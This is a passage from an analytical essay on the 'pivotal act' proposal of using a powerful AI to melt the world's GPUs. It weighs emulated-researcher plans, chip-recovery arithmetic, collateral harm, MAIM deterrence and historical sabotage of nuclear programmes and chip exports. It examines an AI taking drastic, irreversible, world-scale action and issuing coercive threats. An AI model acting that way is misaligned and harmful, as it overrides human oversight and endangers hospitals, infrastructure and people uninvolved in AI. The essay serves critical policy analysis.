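The operators would still have to predict how the emulated people would behave. Joe Collman imagined asking an HCH tree of these people whether the emulated human likes bananas. Someone in the tree who cared about the world might ignore the question and send back advice that would save lives. Garrabrant replied that a person deep in the tree helps most by solving the small chemistry problem in front of them. Collman doubted that anyone would stay so obedient after enough reflection. Hobson expected a small tree to preserve human values roughly,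 but feared that a very large one would fill up with ideas that spread because they are catchy.

These are all forecasts about human psychology in conditions nobody has experienced. Choosing whom to scan may require a more detailed model of people than any other part of the plan, and a physics-only AI could not help with that choice.

As with Yudkowsky's fifty uploads, other people could interfere until the emulated people start work. The wait would be longer here, since NASA's Juno probe took about five years just to reach Jupiter. The plan would fail if, in that time, rivals built a dangerous AI or governments seized the scanner or banned its use. A computer on Earth would be quicker to build but easier to switch off.

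The operators also cannot be sure how far behind their rivals are, because people can badly misjudge how close even their own work is to success. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky recalls that two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them thought flight was 50 years away. He says the physicist Enrico Fermi made the same mistake about a nuclear chain reaction.

### How far brain emulation has come

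To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a mathematical model that fits both. Schons, who led a 2025 report on the field, says that progress is fast but that emulating a human mind is still far off. Scientists have mapped all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. A model based on that map reproduced the fly's response to sugar and an act of grooming, but most of its simulated neurons were inactive, and it could not fly or learn. Even for a worm with about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only half of the neurons for a few minutes.

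In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, on 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120th of normal speed. They had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. Yudkowsky's uploaded researchers would run 1.2 million times faster than this network and would reproduce the actual connections in their brains.

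Brain mapping is becoming much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For a human map to be affordable, at around a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron. New ways of enlarging tissue and tracing neurons may allow researchers to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Recording brain activity is further behind, because no existing method can follow every neuron in a mammal's brain. Researchers may have to infer the activity from the structure of dead tissue, which Schons considers promising but speculative.

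On optimistic assumptions, he expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could take another 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not reproduce any particular person. A pivotal plan needs emulations of particular people, because its operators choose researchers whose knowledge and character they trust, and they would know much less about how a composite mind would behave.

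AI could shorten the wait, though Schons doubts that it will speed up every step, since much of the work involves handling living or dead tissue. Molecular machines might do some of that work faster. But an AI that designed a complete emulation would have to understand brains very well, and Arbital lists limits on an AI's knowledge of cognitive science among the severe drawbacks of a behaviourist genie. Testing is also difficult, because the obvious way to find out whether an emulation thinks like a person is to run it, and an AI that ran it would have access to the most detailed human model anyone has made. The operators would have to keep the emulation on a separate computer and judge it themselves.

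A common objection is that somebody will build an AI more capable than people before anyone can upload a person. An emulated human is one form of human-level AI, and other forms may be easier to build. Schons's dates make that order of events quite plausible. One proposed way around this is to have a limited AI design a molecular factory to make extremely fast computers. This would provide the computers, but human researchers or an AI that knows a great deal about minds would still have to do the neuroscience.

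## How long would disabling computing hardware last if people rebuild or retaliate?

Uploaded researchers would need time to solve the alignment problem, and rival developers with fast computers might not leave them enough. Yudkowsky's swarm of machines would disable those computers by destroying all the GPUs, which he calls "melting" or "burning" them. The physical effect is easy to check by testing whether chips still work, but how long it lasts depends mostly on how people respond.

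### What the example is for

Yudkowsky uses disabling computing hardware only as an example of how large a pivotal act must be. In the 2022 list of arguments that the DeepMind team commented on, he calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed to stop someone else from destroying the world six months or three years later. He says that if it were instead the smallest act that works, he could no longer deny that he advocates it.

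Yudkowsky also uses the example to test AI safety proposals. He asks how someone would use the proposed method to control an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail this test, either because they only work for an AI too weak to do it or because an AI that could do it would not be easy to align.

He calls melting GPUs unrealistic and has another act in mind that he thinks would be easier to align, though he says it is just as far outside the range of ideas politicians will discuss. Using GPUs as the example lets him tell anyone who is outraged that he doesn't plan to melt them. One reader asked whether this had ever reassured anyone, since by his own account the real plan is similarly extreme. Another found it reassuring because it marks the discussion as theoretical.

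Other readers worried about how people would respond to the example itself. Someone might try it with an AI that was neither safe enough nor powerful enough, and developers might race harder if they expected the winner to destroy everyone else's chips.

In Yudkowsky's version, the hardware has to stay disabled. He said in a 2021 discussion that melting the GPU farms would count as a pivotal task if the machines then kept anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend the development of advanced AI until somebody chose to allow it again. Destroying the chips once would cause only "a brief spasmodic costly delay".

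### Who would stop the team?

A commenter in the 2021 discussion asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government to back the team. The commenter thought that without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team as soon as it acted, confiscate its AI and force the team to use the AI for other goals.

Yudkowsky largely agreed. Even if someone had solved alignment, he could not see a realistic way for a team to reach that position in anything like the current world. He did not expect the owners of any leading AI company, or their governments, to go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis might set up an isolated team inside DeepMind or make an emergency pact with Singapore. He called this a further, sociological problem that he did not know how to solve, though it looked much less impossible to him than alignment. He also said the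 difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the team must do before and after it to prevent an immediate collapse.

The commenter had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea had such a large political component, and asked him to mention it more often, warning that researchers might solve alignment and still fail because nobody had worked on the politics. The commenter doubted that Singapore's support would be enough, because larger governments would be tempted to seize the AI and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much valuable property without the owners' consent.

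Yudkowsky pointed out that machines able to find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. A reply about Singapore similarly argued that the country would be a less attractive target for threats if its ally could melt arbitrary objects. But a team that relies on such threats must, like the owner of Hobson's magic map, predict which governments would give in.

The United States would be the hardest country to ignore because it would lose the most computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The team responsible would either live under the US government or have attacked the United States as foreigners.

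Later commenters expected a wider backlash. One thought that violence on this scale would unite people against whoever was responsible, so the act would achieve only one delay. That commenter preferred uniting the public and policymakers against dangerous AI. Another objected that "do not build AGI" is a political demand, because it restricts what people may do, and that a pivotal act tries to turn it into a technical problem. A third concluded that any act that was really pivotal would require the team to become a world government run with the help of its AI.

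As long as the policing machines kept working, an angry public would have no GPUs to build with, so a defender could argue that the backlash would come too late. But the machines would only be looking for chips, so the police could still arrest the people who give the machines their orders. To prevent that, the team would need either a government's protection or machines that also act against people, which would require the AI to know a lot more about people.

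The team could not use practice runs to learn how people would react. Yudkowsky says that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice. An engineer can test a new machine in private until it works, but after the first visible failure here, every government would know what the team was trying to do.

### How quickly the chips could come back

If an act destroyed 99 per cent of the world's AI chips overnight and nothing stopped people from replacing them, the time needed to rebuild the stock would depend on how fast people could make chips. The stock's recent growth gives a rough idea of that rate.

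Computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year, according to the most recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. Two other Epoch AI figures support this. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock, measured by cumulative sales, tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 13.3 million of those were therefore sold in 2025. *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million, and the stock would reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI fitted an older estimate of 3.3-fold to quarterly sales since 2022, which include an exceptional surge in 2023.

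If people rebuild at the old rate of growth, the remaining 1 per cent multiplies by 2.6 each year. The stock regains its former size after T years, where 0.01 × 2.6ᵀ = 1, so T = ln(100)/ln(2.6), or about 4.8 years. Rebuilding might proceed at this rate if the chip industry shrank along with the stock, because its customers had lost their income or its factories were damaged too.

If the factories survive, recovery is much faster. The stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, so a year ago it was 1/2.6, or 38 per cent, of its present size, and the factories have made the other 62 per cent since then. At that rate, they would replace the missing 99 per cent in 0.99/0.62, or about 1.6 years. If governments pay them to double their output, they would need about 0.8 years. If governments ban new AI chips and enforce the ban, the stock does not recover.

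| What people do after losing 99% of the stock | Set-back time if the stock had grown 2.6-fold a year | Set-back time if it had grown 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild in proportion to what is left | 4.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Run the surviving factories at last year's rate | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Double the output of those factories | 0.8 years | 0.7 years |
| Enforce a ban on new chips | No recovery | No recovery |

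The physical act is the same in every row. An AI that knew everything about chips and nothing about people could report that 99 per cent of chips were gone, but it couldn't predict whether the shortage would last ten months or for ever.

Even the row with doubled output may overstate how long recovery would take. If the factories kept expanding as before, with no special effort to rebuild, they would replace the old stock in about nine months. After two years the world would have 5.8 times the old stock instead of 6.8 times, a delay of only two months. With growth this fast, most of the computing power that will exist in two years hasn't been built yet, so destroying only existing chips wouldn't affect it.

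These figures leave out the retirement of old chips. Some of last year's output replaced worn-out chips, so the factories can make a little more than the amount by which the stock grew. But in a slow recovery, some of the new chips would wear out before the stock returned to its old total. Epoch AI considers such losses negligible at present because the stock is growing so quickly. For Nvidia's chips alone, it finds that older generations provide less than half of the total computing power about four years after their introduction.

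New chips also need data centres to run in. Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already running, since installation can take months. If the buildings and their power supply survived, builders could reuse them. If not, they would need to build new ones, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Even if factories doubled their output, the extra chips would sit in storage until the data centres were ready.

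A dangerous project, however, needs only a fraction of the world's computers. One per cent of the stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 200,000 H100s, about twice what OpenAI had at the end of 2023 on Epoch AI's estimate. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million. If a government gave a single project every surviving chip and all new production at the 2025 rate, the project would have that many after about six weeks of production, plus the time to install them. Whether a government would do that or give the chips to hospitals first depends on what it fears and what its voters want.

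### What people could do with fewer chips

One participant in the online debate doubted that even the loss of every chip factory would be pivotal. They argued that a generation later, people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let them build AGI on the old machines, and the world would be different but not obviously better. Another replied that the value of a delay depends on how soon the danger is. For someone who expects AI to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would be very valuable because it would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

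Better algorithms could make up for even a permanent loss of hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. If nobody ever makes another chip, the surviving 1 per cent can do everything the old stock once did after log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 years. A ban on chips would then have to cover research as well, or become stricter over time. In a 2023 article, Yudkowsky called for an international ceiling on the computing power used in training that would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms.

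Developers would also still have trained models to build on, because anyone can download open-weight models and copies would survive on ordinary disks. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities.

People might also get around the policing. Commenters on Yudkowsky's example noted that CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, can do much of the same work as GPUs. Chip designers could also learn how the machines recognize forbidden chips and design an AI chip that looks permitted. To prevent this, the team might have to destroy many more kinds of chip. One reply accepted that the team might need to take further steps but argued that it would by then have the power to take them. If further steps were needed, the team would have to keep predicting what the world's chip designers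 would try next, or detect it quickly.

### Hospitals, payments and electricity

Destroying more kinds of chip would delay AI for longer, but it would also harm more people who have nothing to do with AI. A commenter described this tradeoff as a curve that runs from destroying no computers, which would delay nothing, to destroying all of them, which would indefinitely stop both AI development and the supply chains that depend on computers.

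Even the chips made for AI have many users. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, systems that recommend videos and ads, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

Losing even a small share of ordinary computers can cause widespread disruption. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated at less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some shops couldn't take card payments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, and the computers were undamaged. The harm was so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services.

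A permanent loss would be worse, and the failure of one service could bring down others. Electricity companies use computers to match supply to demand. If those computers failed, banks and hospitals could lose power even if their own computers still worked. A hospital with a generator could keep running for a while, but its suppliers might not.

A small error rate could do a lot of damage. Suppose that there are 20 million AI chips among 2 billion other processors, and that the team's machines classify each one correctly 99.9 per cent of the time (all three numbers are invented). They would miss only 20,000 AI chips, but they would also destroy 2 million other processors. Losing those in games consoles would be a nuisance, but some might be in intensive care wards.

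Better engineering could reduce the number of mistakes but could not determine which ones matter. One chip in a data centre may be training a new AI while an identical chip helps doctors read scans, and an hour later they may swap tasks. Even a rule based on computing power alone would need a human judgement. A commenter joked that an AI told to destroy anything above a certain computing power would have to exempt people, because their brains may well exceed the limit.

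Some of this knowledge is already recorded. The operators could give the AI a list of hospitals to avoid, much as engineers give a bridge designer the traffic load, so the AI would need no model of doctors. But the list would become out of date, and it would have to include the distant data centres that the hospitals rely on, even though the hospitals may not know which ones those are. It also wouldn't show which hospitals could manage on paper records for a week.

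Publishing a list of exemptions would also change what people do, so a list that was accurate at first could become wrong. If hospital computers are exempt, for example, a developer who wants to continue training has a reason to rent them. The team must then either accept the loophole or inspect how hospitals use their machines.

Greater harm would also shorten the delay. A government whose hospitals had stopped working would be under great pressure to restart chip production and would have trouble explaining to voters why a ban on new chips was in their interest. Limiting the damage is an ethical requirement, and sparing hospitals, banks and power companies would also leave fewer people with an urgent reason to rebuild.

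### Threatening sabotage instead of carrying it out

States might hold back one another's AI projects without destroying anything. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state knows this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already approaching this situation.

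The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the idea that neither side in the Cold War dared to use nuclear weapons because the other would destroy it in return. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the comparison is imperfect because retaliation is not the core of MAIM. A state under MAD responds to an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM it has to act before its rival has finished, and so must judge how close the rival is.

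MAIM depends on human responses more than any other plan that involves disabling hardware. If it works, a government decides not to bid for AI dominance, and nobody damages any chips. That government must believe that its rivals would notice the attempt, could stop it and would dare to do so.

These beliefs must be strong to deter a state that expects to gain much more than it could lose. Suppose a state expects to gain B if its bid succeeds and lose C if sabotage by its rivals stops it. If it thinks sabotage has a probability p of succeeding, the bid is worth (1 − p)B − pC. The state is deterred only if this is negative, which requires p > B/(B + C). With a gain of 100 and a loss of 40, the state must think sabotage is at least 71 per cent likely to succeed. With a gain of 1,000 and the same loss, the figure rises to 96 per cent. States that expect superintelligence to decide the future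 of the world will put B very high, so they will be the hardest to deter.

The threatening state has the opposite worry, that it might attack a rival that is not making a bid. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a real bid in 5 per cent of years, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Only 32 per cent of the alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on all of them would usually be sabotaging a project that was not a bid. The same problem arises whenever real bids are rare and the signs are ambiguous. A state can demand better evidence before it acts, but its rival then has less reason to expect sabotage.

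Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make the arrangement more stable by telling one another clearly which steps lead to which responses, allowing some transparency into their data centres, and building them far from cities so that an attack would hurt fewer people. Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 article that states should be less afraid of armed conflict than of someone violating a worldwide halt to large training runs. Commenting on the article, he similarly says that a country should be explicit in advance about what would cause it to use military force. He accepts some risk that the other side would respond with nuclear weapons, but opposes using them first.

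Outsiders know more about where the hardware is than they did when Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made their proposal. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of each country's AI computing power based on customs records. These records can be misleading, however. Epoch AI reported in September that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a pattern consistent with large-scale smuggling. Outsiders also couldn't tell from even a perfect count of chips whether a company was training a superintelligence or serving customers.

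A government that expects sabotage may also mistake an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate against a rival that did nothing, since large computing projects can fail because of faulty parts or bad software. After a real attack, the government still has to decide who did it and whether to respond in kind or more severely. Each side's restraint depends on what it expects the other to do next, and the clear ladder of responses that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want would help only if both sides believed it.

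Another criticism is about how the threatened state would see the threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, call the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that those words describe a bid for total dominance much better, and that threatening to sabotage such a bid is proportionate self-defence. It concedes that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicts that norms will adapt, as they did to mutual assured destruction (MAD).

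Both sides may be right about what the threat means to the state that makes it, but deterrence depends more on how the target sees it. A government that sees its AI programme as a source of medicines and economic growth will probably regard sabotage as an unprovoked attack, whatever its rival calls it. Expecting norms to adapt also means predicting how people will respond, and if norms adapt only after the first sabotage, that may be too late to prevent a war.

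In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that the arrangement would hold. If it failed and a state had to carry out its threat, the setback might be short. A government could move its most important project to other computers in the country, and it would guard them better. The saboteur would then have to strike again. Suppose each strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and delays the project by six months. A delay of ten years requires 20 successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, even if the target never improves its defences. A long delay is much more likely if the target gives up after the first few strikes, but an attack might instead convince its leaders that they need the technology more than ever.

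## What happened when states physically set back a rival's programme?

No government has openly destroyed a rival's AI hardware, so the closest evidence about how a target responds comes mostly from nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, malicious software damaged an Iranian uranium plant in about 2009 and 2010, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Since 2022 the United States has also tried to keep advanced AI chips out of China, without destroying any hardware.

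For most of these cases, analysts have tried to estimate how long the programme took to regain its former capacity. Their estimates differ widely because some of the damage was hard to see and nobody can observe what the target would have done without the attack.

### Iraq after the bombing of Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, wanted the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and all the Israeli aircraft returned.

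The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the raid, partly because they feared how other countries would react. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, but Iraq's response mattered more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in both scientists and funding at the site.

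Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead, which was harder and slower. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3 to 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a decade after the raid Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

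Many people still consider the raid a success. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the general who commanded Israel's air force in 1981 for making the American task easier. On this view, Israel closed Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, and ten years later Iraq still didn't have one.

Critics reply that Osirak was not a quick route to a bomb, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and Iraq's foreign suppliers would probably have noticed any attempt and cut off the fuel. If they are right, the raid delayed a programme that had hardly begun and gave Saddam a reason to start a serious one. The two sides agree on most of what happened after 1981 but disagree about what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, and Iraqi documents cannot fully settle that question.

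The 1991 war makes the raid even harder to judge, because American-led forces attacked Iraq's nuclear sites again after Saddam invaded Kuwait. The Modern War Institute suggests that without the war, the covert programme might have produced a bomb. It cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who calls it the "preventive war paradox" when an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

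An engineer who knew nothing about Saddam could have told Israel that destroying the reactor would close the plutonium route and leave the enrichment route open, and could have estimated how long enrichment would take. But whether Iraq would fund enrichment depended on how Saddam would react to a public humiliation.

### Broken centrifuges at Natanz

Everyone could see who had bombed Osirak, but the attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was meant to go unnoticed. Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged some of the plant's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. As long as Iran's engineers blamed faulty equipment, Iran had nobody to retaliate against and no reason to improve its defences. The secrecy ended in 2010, when security researchers identified the worm.

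Estimates of the number of broken centrifuges agree fairly well. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, puts it at about 980, or a fifth of the plant at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* cites another estimate of about 1,000 out of 9,000. The two shares probably differ because Natanz had thousands of centrifuges that were installed but not running. Iran's president said the attack had affected only a limited number of machines. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that follows nuclear programmes, argued that the damage must have been much more serious, based on data from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites.

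Analysts disagreed far more about the delay. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more, and other early estimates ranged from three to five years. According to the Cato Institute, later assessments reduced the estimate to months.

In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence that Stuxnet did serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the worm may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses its engineers would otherwise have missed. Datamation, drawing on coverage of her article, reports that enrichment output rose in the year after the worm's discovery. Iran also installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels than before. According to Physics Today, intelligence agencies rejected her conclusion and said Stuxnet had undoubtedly slowed production.

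Rising output doesn't show which side is right, because a programme can be delayed and still grow. Suppose a plant's capacity grows by 20 per cent a year and sabotage destroys a fifth of it. Two years later the plant has 0.8 × 1.2² ≈ 1.15 times its original capacity, so an outsider sees growth. Without the sabotage it would have had 1.44 times its original capacity, which is a quarter more. Growing by a quarter takes about 15 months at this rate, so the plant is about 15 months behind.

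Barzashka's stronger claim, that Iran benefited overall, needs more evidence than a rise in output. It depends on how long Iran's engineers would have taken to find the same weaknesses without Stuxnet. But she also points out that Iran was expanding its capacity while other countries believed they had set it back. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns of a similar false sense of security after air strikes. A government that greatly overestimates the delay may waste the time it has gained.

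### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, a deeply buried enrichment plant, and struck Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

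Official estimates of the set-back time soon ranged from a few months to many years. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, reports most of them:

- The US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary report, estimated "maybe a few months".
- Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment in a matter of months.
- The Pentagon estimated one to two years, and its spokesman thought two was more likely.
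- Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said rebuilding the three sites would take years.
- Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the strikes had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons by many years.

The White House called the leaked report "flat-out wrong", and at least one of the report's findings was low-confidence. But some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. The CIA's *Statement from Director John Ratcliffe about Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Grossi could have accepted that, because Iran could start enriching a little uranium somewhere else without rebuilding all of them.

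US intelligence agencies had also estimated how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reported that this estimate rose after the 2025 strikes, but accounts of the report differ on the figures. In one, the estimate rose from nine months to a year. In another (Middle East Eye, 2026), it rose from three to six months before the strikes to about nine months to a year afterwards. Bombing three of the world's best-known nuclear sites therefore seems to have added between three and nine months to the time Iran would need.

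Neither Israel nor the United States had presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. If Iran never made that decision, the strikes did not postpone a bomb, though they gave other countries more time to react if Iran later decided to build one.

Iran's military response in 2025 was limited. It fired missiles at Israel, then at an American air base in Qatar after warning Washington, and a ceasefire followed. Its restrictions on inspectors have lasted much longer. Before the strikes, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025. In September, IAEA head Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November. Inspectors have since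 visited the power station at Bushehr but none of the bombed sites.

They therefore don't know where the 440.9 kilograms are. Iran had threatened before the strikes to move its enriched uranium if attacked, so this part of the response was foreseeable. Vice-President JD Vance admitted the day after the American strikes that the United States did not know whether it had destroyed the material. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the material's location hardly mattered, because Iran had lost the plant that turned uranium into the metal needed for a bomb. His argument would be strong if outsiders could be sure that Iran was not building another such plant.

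On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil normally travels. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June reduced the fighting, but the United States later resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the agreement on the strait, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that in early December Iran was still keeping the strait closed and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. In Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Vance blames the war for the Republicans' losses in the November elections.

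This much larger conflict did little further damage to Iran's nuclear programme. After two months of war, US agencies' estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed since the previous summer, partly because most of the attacks targeted conventional forces.

But Iran does not seem to have rebuilt. On 27 October 2026, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any of the damaged facilities, as Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026) reports. Sixteen months after the first strikes, the delay at those sites had outlasted the shortest estimates. Those estimates may still be right, because they described how quickly Iran could recover if it tried. Iran's leaders may have feared another attack, had more urgent uses for their money during a war, or moved the work elsewhere.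 Either of the first two explanations would mean that Iran's response had lengthened the delay beyond what the bombs alone could cause. If the work moved elsewhere, there might be little delay.

The IAEA cannot tell from satellite images which of these explanations is right. In November 2026 it again reported regular vehicle traffic around the Isfahan tunnels, where it believes Iran stored much of its most highly enriched uranium. Iran had announced another enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 attack. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), four Western governments complained that Iran had not told inspectors exactly where the plant was.

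Iranian officials treat inspections as part of the conflict. A deputy foreign minister said that the IAEA probably wanted access to measure how well American weapons had worked, and he ruled out access until the war was definitively over, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). In late November the head of Iran's nuclear programme said that Iran had built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A team that disabled a rival's computers could face the same problem, because it would need to know how much was left and the attack would give the rival a reason to hide it.

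### Keeping AI chips out of China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow its progress in AI. In 2023 it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading designer, had made just weak enough to be legal. The controls have a similar purpose to disabling hardware, but the United States has not bombed any Chinese data centres, and China keeps every chip it already has.

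Chinese buyers responded partly by stockpiling chips before new rules took effect. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found one Hong Kong company that traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, probably to get ahead of controls expected in April. Other buyers smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes purchases through universities, shell companies and firms in Southeast Asia. C4ADS could trace only tens of millions of dollars along some of these routes, because it excluded shipments whose records didn't name the chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of technology.

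Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly more than half. If the share is a third, smuggling has increased China's AI computing power by 50%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was no evidence of smuggling. In December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026).

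Chinese developers could also use the chips without importing them. Until late 2026 the controls restricted where a chip went but not who used it, so a company in Shenzhen could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, as an investor explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). The Biden administration had written a worldwide licensing rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* says this left a gap in the controls, during which data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore. In November 2026 the United States replaced the rule and began requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

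The largest breach may have been Washington's own decision in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, in return for a quarter of the revenue. On the same day, the Department of Justice announced that it had exposed a network smuggling Nvidia chips to China, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026). By the end of May 2026, the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. If all of them were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would equal about 4.5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

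Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, but in January the government restricted purchases to special cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards* (2026). It later made exceptions for some large technology companies. Approval of a shipment therefore doesn't guarantee delivery. China probably imposed the restrictions partly because it wants its developers to buy Chinese chips, whose makers planned to triple output in 2026.

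American advocates of selling the chips had expected the opposite. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that dependence on American hardware would discourage Chinese companies from developing their own. Huang had similarly warned that the controls were helping Chinese competitors. Huawei, the strongest of those competitors, says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. That fits Huang's warning, but China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, and nobody can tell how fast Huawei would have moved without the controls.

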